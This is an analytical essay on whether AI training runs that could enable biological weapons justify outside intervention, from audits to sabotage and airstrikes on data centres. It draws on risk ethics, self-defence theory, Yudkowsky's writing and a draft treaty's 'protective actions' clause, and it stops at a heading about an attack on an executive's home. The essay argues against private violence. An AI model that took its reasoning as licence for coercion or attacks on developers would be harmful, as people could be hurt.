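# Whether AI training runs that could enable biological weapons justify outside intervention against their developers

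## What the claim says and what it assumes

Some artificial intelligence (AI) models can answer expert questions about biology, and others propose new proteins or whole genomes. Researchers use them to look for medicines and vaccines. The same abilities might also help someone make a biological weapon. The developer of such a model, which may be a company, university or state body, therefore exposes many people to a risk they have no say in. Writers on AI governance, law and ethics disagree about what these outsiders, including foreign states, may do in response.

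By 2026 the question had become practical. In September, McPhillips (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had blocked multiple accounts whose activity could support the development of biological weapons. Three months earlier, the US government had forced the company to switch off two models because of concerns about hacking rather than biology.

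The claim is that when a developer trains a model that could enable biological weapons, the people exposed to the risk, or governments acting for them, may intervene from outside to stop, delay or constrain the work. No known founding text states this claim for biological weapons, so the five premises below are reconstructed from points that different writers make separately.

The closest published argument to this claim is Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, an essay prompted by a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War. It starts from the state's monopoly on force. The United States does not let its citizens own nuclear bombs or tanks with working guns. The essay concludes that nobody should expect any state to leave the most capable AI in private hands once it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. One of its examples is an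 engineered virus. But the essay is about who holds power, and a state could object on those grounds to a developer whose models endangered no one else. The claim about biological weapons rests on what a developer owes to the people it puts at risk.

The best-known arguments for using force against AI projects concern superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. The danger is usually that the system itself escapes human control. A developer's AI contributes to a biological attack only if someone else sets out to make a weapon, so the arguments about superintelligence don't apply here without further support.

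### The five premises

1. The training run may yield a model that materially helps someone make a biological weapon.
2. The harm would fall on people who did not consent to the risk.
3. The developer knows this, or should know it.
4. People exposed to such a risk may act to reduce it.
5. The intended measure is necessary and proportionate, and whoever takes it is entitled to take it.

Premises 1 to 4 support the conclusion that outsiders need not be passive. Justifying any particular measure, whether a safety audit or an air strike, also requires premise 5.

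### Where the biological ability comes from

Premise 1 is about a training run, the computation that produces a model's abilities from data. A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input into an output. At first the parameters are more or less random and the output is useless. The developer's computers then process many examples, measure how far each output is from the right answer, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* explains that engineers hold back some of the data so that they can test the finished model on examples that were not used in training. The finished model is stored as a file. The largest runs use tens of thousands of chips or more for months.

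A general language model, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained mostly on text, and its basic task is to predict what comes next. The text includes scientific papers and laboratory discussion forums, and a model cannot predict the next line of a virology paper well without picking up some virology. It can therefore gain biological ability even if its developer never aimed for it. Developers still have some control over this ability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, they commonly alter the training process to keep dangerous knowledge out, for instance by filtering the data.

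A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to propose new ones. Biological ability is its whole purpose, though its makers usually intend it for medicine. Its strength depends heavily on its training data, so *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the data. It proposes leaving most biological data open and protecting only a narrow band that materially increases the potential for misuse, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). Jassi Pannu, who helped write the framework, told Axios that off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude were not the concern.

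Others do worry about chatbots, for a different reason. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) distinguished language models from biological design tools, as most later writers do. Language models make existing knowledge easier to find and apply, so they lower the barrier for many people, including those with little training. Design tools raise the ceiling of harm, because they could let an already skilled group make something worse than anything known today. Sandbrink's historical evidence concerns the lower barrier. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had a virologist with a doctorate leading its biological weapons work and still failed, apparently because it lacked practical know-how that an AI assistant might have supplied. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a 2025 Washington roundtable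 divided the danger in the same way, though some cautioned that the need for hands-on skill and the variability of experiments still limit progress in biology. Measurements are needed to show how much the models help.

Who the developers are matters a good deal for any intervention. A handful of rich companies make the leading language models. Biological design tools come from many places, including university laboratories, and Sandbrink found that their makers mostly publish them for anyone to use. These tools also don't need a giant data centre. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, describing work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute, noted that a relatively lightweight model tuned by specialists on good genomic data can design viruses that infect bacteria. A US executive order of 2023, since revoked, accounted for this by setting the computing threshold for reporting a thousand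 times lower for models trained mainly on biological data than for other models, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. "Training run" therefore covers both a billion-dollar project and the work of a few researchers with a modest cluster, and a measure that suits one may make no sense for the other.

The distinction between the two kinds of model is also becoming less clear. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, a step in drug development previously done with specialised tools. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) adds that the company does not make protein design generally available in its most capable model.

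### From training to open release

A model passes through up to four stages, and outsiders can do different things at each.

During training, only the developer has the model, unless someone steals the parameters. A developer can also postpone the start of training, as Anthropic decided to do without an outside order. In November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its security and safety work, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

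Next, staff use the finished model internally, and the public may not know that it exists. An analysis in Lawfare mentions a rumour that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had something like its o1 model in-house for some months before release. It adds that another company may already have an unannounced model as capable as the public leader. An outsider who waits for an announcement may therefore act months late.

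Under served access, customers use the model over the internet while the parameters stay on the developer's machines. The developer can make the model refuse requests, watch for suspicious use, shut accounts or withdraw the model altogether. This control allowed Anthropic to block users in September 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) identifies those users as scientists.

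In an open release, the developer publishes the model's parameters. Anyone can then copy the model, run it and remove its protections, and no order to the developer can bring the copies back. Intervention against a developer that plans an open release is therefore useful only before the release. It can still be useful later if the developer keeps the parameters and only lets people use the model, and this difference affects whether stopping the training run is necessary.

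### How far the premises reach

The word "materially" in premise 1 sets a minimum level of uplift, the term researchers use for how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they had before. A model that only repeats a library textbook gives little or no uplift. The word "may" allows the premise to hold even if the probability is small. The size of that probability matters in premise 5, because a measure proportionate to a likely catastrophe can be excessive for an unlikely one.

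Premise 2 is hard to dispute as a matter of fact. A contagious disease is not confined to the developer's customers or country, and most of the people it threatens never agreed to the risk. Whether their lack of consent gives them grounds for complaint is an ethical question, given that ordinary life is full of risks nobody agreed to.

The large companies have more or less conceded premise 3. OpenAI has warned that its next models may help create bioweapons, and in May 2025 Anthropic put protections in place to prevent the use of its Claude Opus 4 model for building biological and nuclear weapons, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns Its Next AI Models May Help Create Bioweapons*. Amodei has written that making such weapons still takes enormous expertise and that he fears AI could remove that barrier. A university group with a design tool is in a different position. *AI and biosecurity* (2024),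 a paper on governance, argues that voluntary risk assessment will not be enough, partly because developers lack expertise in biosecurity. For such a group, the premise may hold only in its second half, that the developer should have known.

The same paper gives the clearest support for premise 4. Society uses formal oversight, rather than relying on scientists' voluntary promises, to protect the human subjects of experiments and to keep live Ebola virus safely contained. Few people think this wrongs the scientists. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, likewise calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis, on top of voluntary safeguards. These arguments for public rules make it reasonable to think that outsiders may intervene, but they don't establish how.

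It is easy to confuse being allowed to do something about a danger with being allowed to do a particular thing about it. Suppose a factory stores explosives carelessly beside a row of houses. The residents may complain, call the inspector or go to court. Even if their complaint is entirely true, it does not follow that they may burn the factory down. The opposite mistake is to conclude, because bombing a data centre would be monstrous, that the people nearby must put up with whatever goes on inside it.

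Premise 5 fills the gap with three conditions. Necessity requires that no less harmful measure would give the same protection. Proportionality requires that the measure do no more harm than it can be expected to prevent. Entitlement requires that whoever acts has the standing to decide and enforce. Whether these conditions are met depends on the measure, so an advocate has to argue premise 5 separately for each one, and an argument that justifies an audit does not thereby justify sabotage.

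A real dispute shows how someone can accept premise 4 and still reject premise 5. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both for every customer in order to comply. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's protections. It argued that the order would do little for safety, because the technique exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find, and that a narrow weakness did not warrant recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It also objected to the procedure, though it said that government should have the power to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent process set by statute. The company has an obvious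 interest in this account, and the order restricted access, not training, but the company's objections closely match the conditions in premise 5.

### The ladder of intervention

The possible measures form a rough ladder, from those that compel nobody to those that kill.

1. Public pressure: protests, boycotts, open letters, resignations by staff. The developer remains free to ignore them.
2. Inspection and audit: outside experts examine the model, its safeguards and its security, by invitation or under a legal duty. The Belfer Center proposes private auditors whom the government would license and who would enforce safety outcomes that it defines.
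3. Liability: courts make a developer pay for harm after the fact, in the hope that the prospect changes its conduct beforehand. *How to solve the misuse problem*, a forum post, raises this for misuse of a model by others and calls it highly controversial.
4. Licensing: the developer needs permission before it trains or releases a model above some level of computation or capability.
5. A court or government halt: an order to stop a particular run or withdraw a particular model. The order of June 2026 belongs on this rung.
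6. Treaty enforcement: states agree on limits and hold one another, and their own companies, to them.
7. Covert sabotage by a state: a government secretly disrupts a project, usually in another country.
8. Armed attack: a state openly destroys the facilities.

The order is approximate. Being refused a licence can harm a developer more than losing a lawsuit, and enforcing a treaty can mean anything from a site visit to a military strike. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, an essay about superintelligence, proposes a treaty that would gather the specialised chips for large AI models into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. The essay acknowledges that this involves force, but of a kind that people can predict and avoid.

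The ladder does not include violence by private individuals. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point cites two incidents in April 2026 as signs that AI may be joining the technologies whose makers and machinery people have attacked. Protesters need no authority because they compel nobody. An inspector, judge or government that compels a developer can cite an office or a law, and others can challenge that claim to authority, though this is far harder when the operation is secret. A person who attacks a developer on private judgment has no office or law to cite, and so fails the condition of entitlement however great the danger.

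## The case for intervention: risk imposed without consent

If nobody ever misuses a developer's model, the developer has injured no one. To justify intervening against the developer anyway, an advocate has to show that endangering people can wrong them even if no harm follows. Philosophers have argued about this for half a century, mostly using drunk drivers, factories and Russian roulette as examples.

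### When others may forbid a risky act

Few philosophers have been more reluctant than Robert Nozick to let the state coerce anyone. His *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) defends only a minimal state that protects people's rights, so an argument for intervention that works on his premises should also work for people who expect more of government.

Nozick describes each person's rights as a boundary around that person. Others may cross it with consent, as a surgeon does when operating on a patient who has agreed. A society can forbid crossings without consent and punish those who make them, or it can allow them on condition that whoever crosses pays the victim full compensation, enough to leave the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened.

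Nozick gives several reasons for not always allowing people to harm others as long as they compensate them, even though allowing it would let useful but dangerous activities continue. One is that money may be unable to make up for some injuries. He sets this aside as a difficult issue, but it matters a great deal for an epidemic, since no payment leaves a dead person as well off as before.

Another reason is fear. Someone told that a stranger may break his arm next month, and will pay him $2,000 if he does, will spend the month afraid, even if he might think another man did well to get $2,000 for a broken arm. A warning that somebody may take his car and pay for it has no such effect. Even if attackers compensate everyone they attack, nobody compensates the many others who were afraid and escaped. Nozick concludes that the public has a legitimate interest in preventing such acts, and a biological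 attack is about as clear a case as there could be. But he adds that people may not forbid an act merely because it makes them uneasy; it must also cross the boundary of someone's rights.

Nozick also objects to the price that full compensation sets. Suppose a developer would pay up to $100 for permission to endanger a woman who would accept $60. Full compensation gives her $60 and leaves the developer with the whole gain from the deal, though she could have held out for more in a real negotiation. Nozick calls the price they would have agreed on "market compensation", and he thinks the best way to discover it is to negotiate beforehand.

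These arguments concern acts that do cross a boundary, but most risky acts never will. Nozick's example of a risk is a man who insists on punishing wrongdoers himself and may well punish the wrong person. Nozick argues that if this is likely enough, the people the man threatens may stop him until they have checked whether he is right. The likelihood can fall short of certainty, but Nozick gives no figure. Because this stop is provisional, it resembles a pause for an outside audit much more than the permanent closure of a laboratory.

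People who impose a ban may also owe something to those they stop. Warren (2026), in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State*, quotes Nozick's principle that whoever prohibits a risky activity must compensate those whom the prohibition disadvantages. Nozick had in mind cases like an epileptic who may not drive and so loses something that most people rely on. He did not mean to reward someone for giving up playing Russian roulette on other people, and he admitted that he had not worked out the details. Training a large model isn't an ordinary part of life like driving, so outsiders might owe a company nothing for stopping a reckless run. A university group that has to drop a vaccine project because of a rule aimed at others has a much better claim to compensation.

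### Paying everyone in advance

Some writers on AI risk have used this kind of reasoning to demand "apocalypse insurance". A company can take a huge risk with other people's lives, keep the profit if things go well, and be unable to pay if they go badly, which these writers regard as a form of theft. Ordinary liability insurance pays out after an accident, which is no use if the accident kills everyone. They conclude that the developer should pay each person it endangers in advance, at a price that person would accept, or else stop.

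The argument is usually aimed at superintelligence. Most biological attacks would leave survivors, so compensation is at least possible, but the prospect of paying it may not change a developer's behaviour much. In Nozick's formula, that prospect fails to deter when *p* × (*C* + *D* + *E*) is smaller than (1 − *p*) × *G*, where *p* is the chance of getting caught, *C* the compensation, *D* the personal cost of a trial, *E* the cost of the investigation and *G* the gain from the act. For a developer, *p* would be the chance that an attack happens and investigators trace it to the model, which could be tiny. *C* can't exceed what the company and its insurers own. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes to cover part of the shortfall with catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if the disaster occurs.

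Paying in advance also has problems. If everyone must agree to the price, anyone can veto it, and someone who is already rich may refuse any sum. The price depends on the probability of harm, which nobody has an agreed way to estimate. A developer might also offer people a share of the wealth it expects its AI to create, which costs it nothing today. Apocalypse insurance is more convincing as an argument than as a scheme, because even people who dislike regulation have a reason to object when a company endangers others and pays them nothing.

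Murray Rothbard, an economist who wanted no state, would have rejected even that. In *The Ethics of Liberty* (1982) he allowed force only against a direct and immediate threat, one that somebody has openly begun to carry out. He thought that allowing force against vague future dangers would excuse any tyranny. He had already made this complaint about Nozick, writing in a passage Warren quotes that once people may use force against an activity because it is risky, "the sky is the limit". By Rothbard's test a training run threatens nobody, because the person who may one day misuse the model hasn't started and may not even have thought of it.

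Warren sees a difference in kind between starting to cross a boundary, as an armed robber does when he tries to enter a house, and merely making a crossing more likely, as a group of known robbers does by meeting for pizza. He also objects that Nozick would let people stop activities whose risks are unknown. This second objection is the more serious one for intervention against developers, because nearly every new biological tool carries some unknown risk, and a rule that let outsiders stop them all would stop much of biology. An advocate of intervention therefore needs evidence that a particular kind of model adds danger, and can't rely on the fact that nobody has ruled it out.

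The demand for immediacy is harder to defend. Warren concedes in a footnote that his approach does not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments, and training a model with biological abilities resembles both in some ways. Few people think the police must wait until a drunk driver's car mounts the pavement, even though the driver isn't attacking anyone. Waiting also poses a practical problem with AI, because after an open release it is too late to do anything about the model by the time somebody begins an attack. Rothbard could answer that the police should go after the attacker, but that works only if they know who the attacker is.

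### One danger, counted two ways

To begin estimating what a developer would owe, suppose, using invented figures, that a model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10 million people. Multiplying the two gives 1,000 expected deaths a year. This is an average over many possible years, and in almost all of them the added risk would cause no deaths.

The attack would kill 1 in 800 of the world's 8 billion people. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, each person's annual risk of death rises by 1 in 8 million. Someone who priced that risk as though their life were worth $10 million would ask the developer for $1.25 a year. Most people wouldn't bother to collect so little, but the developer would owe $10 billion a year across the world's population.

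The same gap appears when regulators set limits. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, recount how Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, proposed yearly limits on each person's risk of death from nuclear power. His upper bound was 1 in 10,000, about the level of the routine risks people normally accept, and his design target was 1 in 100 million. The table applies both figures to everyone alive, which Starr did not do.

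| | Yearly chance of death per person | Expected deaths a year among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| Starr's upper bound | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| Invented model | 1 in 8 million | 1,000 |
| Starr's design target | 1 in 100 million | 80 |

The invented model is well within the upper bound. It would still be within it if it were several hundred times more dangerous, because the limit applies to each person's risk, regardless of how many people are exposed. If 50,000 people live near a power station that just meets the upper bound, the limit permits five expected deaths a year. For a danger that reaches everyone, the same limit permits 800,000. The invented model would fail Starr's design target, but even that target permits more deaths when more people are exposed.

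Total expected harm may not be all that matters. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. But he declines to condemn such a risk on this calculation alone. It multiplies a very small probability by a very large loss, and decision theorists disagree about how far to trust the result. Starr's worry about relying on the total was political. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, he thought autocratic governments simply added up expected harm, while democratic ones also considered how heavily it fell on each individual.

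A per-person limit sets how much more danger one individual has to live with. A government can use the total to judge how much is at stake for the public, and in a mass attack the deaths would come all at once. There is good reason to consider both. Developers have the most reason to quote the per-person limit alone, which supports Khlaaf and Myers West's complaint that AI companies have been setting their own thresholds. In Starr's view, technical experts in a democracy should measure a risk and let others decide whether it is acceptable.

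Small risks also add up. Häggström considers someone who would accept a 2 per cent chance of human extinction from one new model. That person would presumably accept the same risk from the next model, and from each competitor's. After a few dozen releases, extinction would be more likely than survival. In the invented example, each developer could truthfully report that its model added only 1,000 expected deaths a year, but ten such models would together add about 10,000.

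### Having no say

Even if the developer paid its $10 billion, people might object that nobody had asked them. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge just as it begins to lift and asks his passengers whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would say no, but the driver did at least ask. Häggström points out that the head of an AI company has asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives he may be putting at risk.

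Getting consent from eight billion people is difficult. In medicine, informed consent includes the right to refuse. Häggström takes up the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's argument that hardly any large engineering project could go ahead if everyone had such a veto, but that people without one haven't really consented. Häggström therefore calls for collective consent through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters know something about it. He also thinks developers should have to show that a model's risk is small before they release it. His main concern is AI that escapes human control, but both demands also make sense for AI that could enable biological weapons. However, an election in the developer's country would not give the consent of people in other countries.

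In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) try to explain why it is wrong to impose risks on people without asking them. In one of their cases, an experimental self-driving car nearly hit a ten-year-old boy in Chandler, Arizona. His family complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to be part of the test. The boy was unhurt, and Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that the complaint is about domination rather than injury, where domination means living at the mercy of someone else's will. Even a kind master who never interferes with his slave dominates him, because he could interfere whenever he liked.

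Theorists of domination look for a difference in power, dependence that people can't escape without great hardship, and arbitrariness, meaning that whoever imposes the risk can do so at will and with impunity. A developer of a dangerous model could easily meet the first two conditions. It can endanger a farmer in Peru, who can do nothing comparable in return and can't move out of reach of a contagious disease. Whether its power is arbitrary depends on the law, because a developer that has to answer to inspectors and courts can't act entirely at will.

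The remedy for domination is therefore control over the developer, which may not require stopping it. If the people exposed to the risk had a real say through a regulator, the developer might dominate nobody, even if it carried out the same training run with the same remaining risk. This makes domination a strong argument for inspection and licensing but a weaker one for a ban. It also raises a problem for some governments that might intervene, because a government that decides alone which risks the rest of the world must run has much the same kind of power as the developer.

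Others explain the wrong differently. John Oberdiek, whose view Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss, compares imposing a risk on someone to laying traps in her path, which leaves her fewer safe ways to go even if she never steps on one. Rahul Kumar says that a drunk driver violates a reasonable expectation that others will keep the danger within acceptable limits. On all these accounts, the driver wrongs even a pedestrian he narrowly misses.

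One objection is that everyone imposes risks on people who never agreed to them. Motorists, airlines and people who go shopping with a cold all do it. If each such act wronged someone, ordinary life would have to stop. Warren quotes the political philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who joked that people with absolute rights of this kind would be unable to lift a finger for fear of encroaching on one another.

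Hansson argues in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) that people have a right not to have risks imposed on them, but that this right is overridden when the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Drivers endanger one another, and in exchange they can all travel. Even people who never drive benefit from deliveries and ambulances. The exchange requires drivers to follow rules, such as staying sober and maintaining their brakes, and a drunk driver takes the benefits while breaking those rules.

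Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) analyse AI systems in general by asking who decides about a risk, who benefits from it and who bears it. They argue that people who bear a risk without any say in it depend on those who decide, and that the deciders are responsible for what they impose. A paying customer of an AI company bears some risk and gets a useful product, while the Peruvian farmer may only bear the risk. The exchange would be fairer if new medicines from such models reached him. It also matters whether the developer took the precautions that others in its position take. Hansson's test therefore counts against some developers of biologically capable models, namely those that skip affordable safeguards or whose benefits go to people other than those they endanger.

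### When someone else would do the harm

A complaint against the developer does not settle what people may do to it. Ethicists who write about self-defence ask whether a person is liable to defensive harm, meaning that he has lost, through his own conduct, the right not to be harmed in defence of others. A murderer may deserve punishment years after the crime, but a person is liable to defensive harm only while there is a threat to avert, and only to the harm needed to avert it.

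Philosophers disagree about what makes someone liable. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that an attacker loses his right not to be killed because he will otherwise violate his victim's right to life, whether or not he is at fault. On her view, a woman may defend herself against a truck driver who is about to run her down, even if someone has drugged him and he has no idea what he is doing. She may not save herself by killing a bystander, who isn't about to violate anyone's rights.

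Jeff McMahan, in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005), made liability depend on moral responsibility instead. In one of his cases, a motorist maintains his car and drives carefully, but a freak event sends it towards a pedestrian. The motorist is not to blame, but he chose to drive knowing that cars occasionally go out of control, so McMahan thinks he should be the one to suffer if one of them must. In another case, someone has secretly rigged a man's phone so that his next call will set off a bomb. McMahan does not hold the man liable, because he could not have known.

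A developer who intends no harm doesn't seem liable to intervention on Thomson's account. It isn't about to kill anyone during training, and if an attack comes, the attacker is the one who violates the victims' rights. Liability is easier to establish on McMahan's account. A company that has publicly warned about its own models, as OpenAI has, can't plead ignorance, as the man with the phone can. McMahan also doesn't require a liable person to carry out the harm himself. He has argued that executives of the United Fruit Company, who pressed the US government to overthrow Guatemala's in 1954, shared responsibility for the violence although they did none of the fighting. Unlike the developer, however, the executives wanted the outcome they helped bring about.

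Nozick proposed a formula for how much harm a defender may inflict on an attacker. Let *H* be the harm the attacker is about to do and *r* his degree of responsibility for it, from 0 to 1. The defender may inflict at most *f*(*H*) + *r* × *H*, where *f*(*H*) is at least as large as *H*, and has a duty to retreat if repelling the attack would take more. Giving a developer a low value of *r* doesn't make the formula fit, because a defender could still inflict *f*(*H*) even if *r* were zero. Nozick meant that term for the person who does the harm, and in a biological attack that person is not the developer.

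A wrongdoer's free choice to misuse a model does not always remove the developer's responsibility, though some people think it does. A decorator who leaves a customer's front door open when going out shares the blame for a burglary, since burglars are the reason people lock doors. Likewise, misuse is the reason for a model's safeguards, and a developer that neglected them could not put all the blame on the person who misused the model. How much responsibility the developer bears depends on what it knew, how much control it had, and how much its model added to what the attacker could have done anyway. Three more familiar trades show how these factors vary.

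Carelessly stored explosives can go off by accident and kill the neighbours, so few people would object if the authorities removed them at once. A model doesn't kill people just by being stored on a company's servers. Its developer still has a duty to guard the parameters, as the owner of explosives has a duty to guard them, because a thief could do harm with either.

A developer that serves a model over the internet is more like someone who sells a chemical with both ordinary and dangerous uses. Most customers are honest, but the seller still decides whether to make each sale. He acts wrongly if he ignores a suspicious order or refuses to check who is buying. If he makes reasonable checks and a clever criminal still deceives him, the criminal bears nearly all the responsibility.

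A scientist who publishes research gives up control over it, much as a developer does in an open release. Publication has great value, and a paper that repeats what is already in textbooks adds little danger. But a scientist who knows that her paper would supply the one thing a would-be attacker lacks has a much stronger duty to hold it back. Unlike most papers, a model can answer follow-up questions and help with a user's particular difficulty, so the freedom to publish a finding doesn't automatically extend to releasing a model.

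Liability also comes in degrees. A careless chemical seller can lose his licence, stock and profits without being wronged, but he keeps his right not to be injured or killed. A developer that trains a dangerous model without adequate safeguards is in a similar position. It can fairly be made to pay, admit inspectors, and delay or abandon the run. Its cleaners and junior staff had no part in the decision and are liable to even less. If a wrongdoer tries to use the model, defensive force should be used against him before anyone else.

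The people at risk therefore have a genuine complaint, and a claim to protection from someone with the authority to provide it. This does not yet give anyone a right to use force, least of all private individuals. To justify force, an advocate would have to show that the developer bears enough responsibility for a killing that someone else would commit, and that ordering the developer to stop would not protect people just as well.

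## The case for leaving force to the law

Many people who think AI developers are endangering the world also oppose using force against them except under a law. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of the best-known defenders of this view. He writes about the danger of a superintelligence killing everyone, so not all of his arguments apply to biological weapons.

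### From the TIME article to the 2026 essay

In March 2023 Yudkowsky argued in TIME that governments should ban large training runs worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for their own armies, and track the specialised chips that such runs need. If a country outside the agreement started a run, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Critics shortened this to a demand for bombing data centres, and some called it a disguised incitement to private attacks.

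Yudkowsky explained his position on force in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, published in 2026 after an attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive. He says he meant that states should defend a ban that was already working, not that one person should attack a single data centre while all the others kept running.

The essay starts from the libertarian point that every law ultimately rests on violence. A person who refuses to pay a tax, refuses to pay the fine and then tries to escape from jail may get shot. Yudkowsky accepts this, but he thinks most people rightly see a difference between a tax collector and a bandit, because someone who pays the tax knows that nobody will shoot them. In a well-run state, force comes from a few known institutions whose rules an ordinary person can learn. But laboratory staff threatened with private violence can't find out which strangers object to their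 work or what would satisfy them.

Lawful force is easier to live with because people can avoid it by obeying the law, but it can still be unjust. Yudkowsky gives the example of a peasant who must hand over two-thirds of his harvest and gets little in return. He can avoid violence by paying, but the law is still bad. A ban on biological design tools could likewise be clear and well publicised but far too broad.

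Yudkowsky also thinks the reach of a danger should determine who makes the rules. If a product threatens only customers who know the risk, he would normally leave the matter to them and the company. If it threatens bystanders, as cigarette smoke does, a city or country can decide for itself. If it can kill people on the other side of the planet, he thinks the rules should be negotiated internationally. An epidemic started with a model's help could spread that far, so his argument applies to biology with little change.

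Yudkowsky's argument that private violence would achieve nothing is harder to apply to biological weapons. He writes that if the head of an AI company tried to shut it down, the owners would replace him, and if a government ruined one company, its rivals would buy the chips. Closing 5 per cent of AI research would not save 5 per cent of the lives at stake, he argues, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. He compares a would-be attacker to the parent of a child with cancer, who gains nothing by doing something terrible, even if the diagnosis is certain.

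Each model that could enable biological weapons adds to the risk, so stopping one could reduce the danger somewhat even if others remained. The argument against private violence in these cases therefore can't rest on futility alone. It also depends on who is entitled to decide, how often people who act alone are mistaken, and how violence affects the chances of passing a law.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

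The law that Yudkowsky wants would have to be a treaty, and MIRI has drafted one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is low, about a quarter of the computation used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips of the time, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site.

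Article XII lets a member state take "protective actions" if it has credible evidence that a state or other actor is trying to build a superintelligence despite the ban, or is about to. These actions must be necessary and proportionate, and can include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The acting state must limit harm to civilians where practical, "subject to mission requirements", and may not use the operation to annex territory or change a government. It must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and it must stop once the threat is gone. The other members promise not to retaliate. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, reviews each action and can call for sanctions against a state that went too far.

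Force should also be a last resort, used only after a state has tried other measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. But Scher and colleagues make an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and the state that wants to act would be the first to decide whether it faces one. Article XII justifies pre-emptive action by the scale and speed of the threat, and a state that accepted this reasoning could describe almost any large secret training run as an emergency. The Council's review might restrain that state next time, but it could not undo a strike that had already happened.

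Most arms-control treaties do not state threats of this kind. Scher and colleagues spell them out because they think clear threats deter better and written limits make abuse harder. Yudkowsky similarly thinks that many wars have started because one side did not foresee what the other would do, and he mentions Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, he would want diplomats to tell it plainly that the site would be destroyed with conventional weapons. He would accept some risk of nuclear retaliation, though he doubts that North Korea would retaliate that way.

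A state could not use Article XII to stop a biological model as such, because the article limits protective actions to preventing superintelligence. Many biological design tools would not even need approval, because their training runs use less computation than the lower limit. Scher and colleagues expect their halt to reduce misuse of AI, and they mention biological weapons as a technology that may be too hard to defend against. But a treaty on biological models would need a trigger other than computation, and a vague trigger could get people killed if the treaty allowed force.

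### States that never signed

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not consented to it. If a group of countries bans a kind of training run and then bombs a country that never joined, the group is not enforcing the treaty, because that country has broken no promise. The members' agreement not to regard the strike as aggression doesn't bind the victim or its allies either.

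Article XII nevertheless applies explicitly to non-members, and it also applies to former members. A state may leave the treaty after 12 months' notice, but during that time it must surrender or disable its large groups of chips. The remaining members may still act against it if it later tries to build a superintelligence.

Yudkowsky could reply that a country with clear warning can predict the strike and avoid it. Warning does make a strike less harmful than a surprise attack, because everyone in the building has a chance to leave. But it doesn't give anyone the authority to use force, since a criminal gang can also announce exactly whom it will hurt and what it wants.

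The Security Council offers a better answer, because it can impose duties on states that belong to no particular treaty. Scher and colleagues point out that it sanctioned North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, although the country had already left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A strike authorised by the Council would have a much stronger claim to be law enforcement. However, any of the five permanent members can veto an authorisation, and Article XII treats an appeal to the Council as a step to try without requiring a state to obtain its permission.

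Without that permission, the attackers need another justification. Scher and colleagues cite the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The strength of that claim depends on the law on force between states, not on their treaty. Their precedents include the cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, reportedly by the United States and Israel, and the two countries' airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. These show that states sometimes use force to stop a weapons programme, but they don't establish that the attacks were legal.

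### The attack on Sam Altman's home

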